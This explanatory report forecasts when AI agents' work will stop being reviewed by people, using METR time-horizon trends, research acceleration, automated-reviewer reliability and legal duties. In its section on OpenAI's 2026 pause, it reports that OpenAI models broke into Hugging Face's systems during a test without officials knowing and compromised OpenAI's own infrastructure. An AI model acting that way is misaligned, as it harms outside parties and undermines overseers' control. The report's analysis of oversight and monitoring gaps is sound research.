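OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and describes this as a system that works under human supervision. The date is a company target, so it is weaker evidence about timing than a measured trend. In the main case, agents would complete about 89 percent of eight-hour tasks at work by then. That would be very useful with review, but still below the 95 percent threshold.

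### What the dates refer to

Only some of these forecasts concern task length at all, and they use different success rates:

| Source | Event | Date | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | 200-hour benchmark tasks | July 2027 | Extrapolation of capability |
| Malo and colleagues | 167-hour benchmark tasks at 80% success | September 2028 to August 2030 | Extrapolation of capability |
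| *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* | Horizons at which AI matches human reliability | 2026 to 2027 | Extrapolation of capability |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Forecast of capability |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher under supervision | March 2028 | Company target |

None of these papers forecasts when agents will be used without human review. Malo and colleagues come closest to saying so when they warn that their dates don't show when agents could reliably build and maintain complete products. They also count human oversight as part of the cost of building software with agents, so in their account, customers can benefit from better agents while still checking the work.

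Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because many draw on the same data. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks. Anyone who treats that report and METR's trend as independent confirmations of fast progress is counting some of the same measurements twice. Forecasts can also share assumptions. A METR researcher has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026), so forecasts from the two versions rest on some of the same assumptions.

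Forecasting unreviewed use would require several years of data on how much work people leave unchecked at each task length. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI performs and how well they oversee their agents' actions. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's figures on research automation. Regular figures on oversight could support a similar extrapolation for review if they separated five-minute tasks from eight-hour ones and human checks from automated ones.

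## What could bring unreviewed work sooner or later than the trend implies?

In the main case, agents succeed on 95 percent of eight-hour tasks at work in August 2028. This assumes that growth continues at November's rate and that people stop reviewing once the success rate justifies it. The date could come about seven months earlier if AI research keeps speeding up or if automated reviewers work well. It would come about seven months later if growth slowed from 2028, and 14 months later if a failure cost ten times as much. The formula leaves out two other forces. Agents may produce more than people can read, which would end review before agents are reliable, and a legal duty of human oversight may keep review going however reliable they become.

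### AI that speeds up AI research

Agents now help build their successors. If better agents speed up that work, each doubling of the horizon could take less time than the one before.

The best evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks up to late October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Their main public evidence is the company's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did earlier, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

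The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The main case uses horizons from several developers, so 1.4 may be the better guide to how much their progress has sped up.

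*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Outsiders therefore can't check the bottleneck finding, which matters most for the next two years. Anthropic also redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts.

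The 3.6-month doubling time already reflects part of this speed-up, because some of the models METR measured in November came from research that was already going faster. Applying the full speed-up to it would therefore count that part twice. Further acceleration would bring the date forward. The main case requires 5.6 more doublings, which take about 20 months at the 3.6-month rate. If the pace of progress doubles every year from now on, they take about 13 months, and the date moves to January 2028.

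How likely that is depends on how much AI has had to multiply researchers' labour to produce the speed-up so far. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates this from the doubled pace of progress in capabilities. Because capabilities also depend on computing power, methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying labour four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year, far sooner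 than anything in the main case.

A speed-up that large would be hard to achieve with full human review. Experts in the GDPval study took 27 percent as long to review a task as to do it. At that rate, people who checked everything could get through at most 3.7 times as much work, even if the agents finished instantly. If researchers' labour really has multiplied tenfold, they must either check most agent work far faster than those experts did or leave it unchecked.

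Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. He thinks a doubled pace of progress without a shortage of computing power is evidence against the strictest views of how much computing power limits progress. But the shortage could still come later, and some better methods may work only in larger models, so more research at the same scale would achieve less.

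Faster progress can also delay unreviewed work. If an agent does one eight-hour job each working day, the 60 clean reviews that support a 95 percent success rate take nearly three months, longer than the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A firm that restarted its count with every new model might never reach 60.

### More work than people can read

Until June 2026, agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour days) for each day a person worked, OpenAI reported in September.

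If the agents worked at human speed, reviewing all their work at GDPval's rate would take 6.7 hours of the researcher's eight-hour day. If they worked five times as fast, it would take 33 hours. The real burden is smaller, because agents spend some of their time waiting or monitoring training runs, which leaves little to read. But within a few months, agents went from running for fewer hours than their users worked to running for three times as many, and no company can train reviewers that quickly.

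Output can outgrow the number of people available to review it, as it did at the software company He and colleagues describe. This brings unreviewed work forward without making the work any safer. The main case leaves it out because it is unrelated to success rates.

### When a model does the checking

Codex and Claude Code already let a model approve some of an agent's actions. Osmani describes a further step, a manager agent that starts when triggered, assigns work, keeps verifying the results and returns only the decisions a person must make. Some people with this kind of set-up may already run hundreds or thousands of agents.

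Automated checks make the word "unreviewed" ambiguous. Suppose one agent writes a change, another approves its commands and a third reads the finished code. An engineer reads the third agent's two-line summary and accepts the change. One company might honestly log this as a human approval and another as an automated review. Under the definition used here, the work is unreviewed because only machines have looked at it.

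Whether review is becoming more or less common can depend on how it is defined. At He and colleagues' company, human review declined while automated review spread to most changes, so someone who counts automated review could say that review was becoming more common there.

Automated checking could let agents work without human review sooner. If an automated reviewer catches 70 percent of an agent's failures and never rejects correct work, the agent needs only an 85 percent success rate for 95 percent of accepted results to be right. On METR's curve, agents reach 85 percent about seven months before they reach 95 percent, which moves the main case to January 2028.

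That calculation assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch any failure. But the agent and its reviewer may be the same model, or may have been trained on mostly the same data. If a request is ambiguous, both may misread it in the same way, and the reviewer will then approve work that was done carefully but isn't what the user wanted.

The table shows the share of accepted results that are correct when an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time. In the first case, each reviewer independently catches 70 percent of failures. In the second, half of the failures come from mistakes that all reviewers share, so no reviewer catches them.

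| Number of automated reviewers | No shared mistakes | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One | 93% | 86% |
| Two | 98% | 88% |
| Three | 99% | 89% |

With no shared mistakes, a second reviewer is enough to bring the share of accepted results that are correct above 95 percent. When half the mistakes are shared, that share never exceeds 89 percent, however many reviewers the firm adds, and a single reviewer brings the main case forward by less than three months. The figure of half is invented, but a firm can estimate its own by having people check a random sample of the results that automated reviewers accepted. A reviewer from a different developer might also help, if it makes different mistakes.

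Automated monitoring can also miss harmful behaviour, so an absence of alarms is weak evidence that an agent did nothing wrong.

### Splitting long projects into checkable parts

Agents might complete long projects together before any one of them can do a long task alone, if agents can also divide the projects into short parts. Cotra doubts this will fully work, but thinks it may work surprisingly well for many software projects. Agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records and plans than a human team would.

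Splitting a project into parts raises the success rate only if something checks each part. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of five hours on work tasks and a constant failure rate has a one in 256 chance of completing a 40-hour project. If it splits the project into 20 two-hour parts, it has a 76 percent chance of succeeding on each part, but its chance of getting all 20 right without retries is still one in 256.

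If each part has a perfect test, the agent can repeat failed parts until all of them are right, provided that repeated attempts can succeed, which isn't true of every task. But if the test accepts a fifth of wrong results, each accepted part is right 94 percent of the time, and all 20 are right in 29 percent of projects. Even when every part is right, the parts may not fit together, and testing them separately won't reveal that.

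If a 40-hour project is split into shorter tasks and people use the whole result without reading it, forecasters should count it as one 40-hour task. Otherwise a company could leave a week of work unchecked while recording no task longer than two hours.

### Computing power and the cost of long runs

*METR Time Horizons*, published early in 2026, gives a reason to expect slower growth. Reinforcement learning at first used little of the computing power available for training, so companies could expand it quickly. They can't keep expanding it that quickly once it uses a large share.

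If reinforcement learning uses 5 percent of training compute and grows tenfold a year while total training compute grows 3.5-fold, its share rises to 14 percent after one year and 41 percent after two. Nearly tripling again would take the share above 100 percent, so after that reinforcement learning compute can grow hardly any faster than the total. According to the post, both compute and horizons historically grew about three- to fourfold a year, which for horizons is close to METR's original seven-month doubling time. If the current rate lasts through 2027 and the seven-month rate then returns, the main case moves from August 2028 to March 2029.

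The slowdown hasn't arrived so far. The post also guessed that models would have six-month horizons, or roughly 1,000 working hours, in early 2028, and that AI would then speed up research about twofold. METR's estimate of the research speedup at Anthropic reached twofold when the best models had horizons of about a week. Faster research could offset a slower expansion of reinforcement learning, so a return to the old rate in 2027 looks less likely than when the post appeared.

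The cost of running agents also affects which tasks firms hand over and how closely they watch them. It doesn't enter the review threshold, since a firm pays for the run whether or not anyone reads the result. But if a run costs $1,000 and 30 percent of runs have gone wrong by the halfway point, a reliable check at that point saves $150 on average. People therefore have a reason to keep intervening in expensive runs, even when they would be willing to skip the final review.

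Heavy use of AI is already expensive. In August, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used more than $7,000 a day of tokens, the small units of text by which companies price AI use. At $100 an hour, that would buy 70 hours of a professional's time. Monitoring adds to the cost. OpenAI estimates that it takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At the current rate of progress, a 20 percent increase in cost would probably delay wide use by much less than a slowdown in training would.

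### Liability, insurance and legal duties

If a firm has to compensate others for an agent's mistakes, each uncaught failure costs it more. If that cost rises from $5,700, as in the main case, to $57,000, the review threshold rises from 95 to 99.5 percent, which METR's curve reaches in October 2029.

Insurance could bring unreviewed work sooner or later than the trend implies. A firm whose insurer pays for most failures has less reason to review an agent's work, at least until the insurer raises its premium. An insurer might instead refuse to cover unreviewed work, or require a named person to sign it off. The firm would then have to keep reviewing, or bear the full loss from any failure itself, until the insurer had enough claims data to change its terms.

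Some legal duties can't be expressed as a cost. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee AI systems in uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. Both rules still apply when an agent reaches a 99 percent success rate, so the formula gives no date for the work they cover.

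Most software work falls outside both rules, and a formal duty doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the work. At Manji's startup, agents approved work from his account, and that satisfied the company's own rules. Much work could likewise go unread but look reviewed under a law that requires a signature.

### OpenAI's pause in July and August 2026

A company can also take access away from an agent that is getting better at its job. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI's officials had been unaware of the attack.

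On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran the computing environments for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It later restored the service with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

On 7 August, early evidence suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might have critical hacking abilities under the company's safety framework, so OpenAI moved work on it into more secure environments. In the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59 percent over the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of that fall. These figures imply that the Astra-class share dropped from about a quarter to a tenth, while the total fell by only about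 2 percent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives both developments as reasons for its new safeguards. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, though smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. 刘 reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said new models were still coming soon but the pause would affect later releases.

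Capability kept rising despite this. By November, GPT-6 Astra and other models could finish tasks a working week long. A two-week pause is about an eighth of a doubling time, so its direct effect on the main case is small.

The restrictions on Astra matter more for the forecast. Under the formula, people can leave a more capable agent alone for longer. But an agent that is better at software is often better at breaking into it, and OpenAI limited where Astra could run because of that ability. A firm might do the same with an agent whose success rate had just passed the firm's review threshold. The limit would end when the firm was satisfied with its safeguards, and the timing of that is unpredictable.

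OpenAI's shift of computing power to other models also suggests that many customers who lost access to their best agent would use the next best. If that model were one doubling behind, they would get 95 percent success on eight-hour tasks 3.6 months later, in late 2028.

A broader slowdown would have a much larger effect. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. If the industry halved its pace now, the main case's date would move to April 2030. But Chan and Huamani note that Amodei made this call in the same weeks that METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up.

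### Is reliability the limit, or are institutions?

People who expect the trend to predict deployment think unreliable agents are the main obstacle. They expect that once agents succeed often enough, checking their work will waste money, and competitors who stop checking will win. Some of OpenAI's experience supports this. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. As agents got good at that job, fewer researchers came, apparently because the agents' help was good enough, and one team stopped holding office hours.

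The opposing view is that rules, incentives and habits decide when review ends. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* suggests that attempts to protect jobs may also affect what gets automated. Human review moved in opposite directions at He and colleagues' company and in open-source projects, which supports this view because better models alone would not explain both trends.

Reliability is still the main limit for eight-hour tasks. Agents complete roughly 40 percent of them unaided, according to OpenAI's figures, which is too low for most firms to use the results without checking them, even where the law allows it. If the main case is right, agents will be reliable enough for much ordinary software work by late 2028. Liability, contracts and access restrictions would then cause most of the remaining delay. They could add years in medicine or payments, where one mistake can do far more harm.

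The trend is therefore a better guide to the earliest date when skipping review would be sensible than to when people will actually skip it. Some will stop reviewing before that date, as overloaded reviewers already have. The next two years should help show whether the end of review depends more on agents' reliability or on institutions. If it depends on reliability, human review should fall first for the kinds of work in which agents succeed most, and fall again with each better model. If it depends on institutions, review should fall after changes in staffing, default settings or rules. So far the evidence fits the second pattern better, but nearly all of it concerns tasks much shorter than eight hours.
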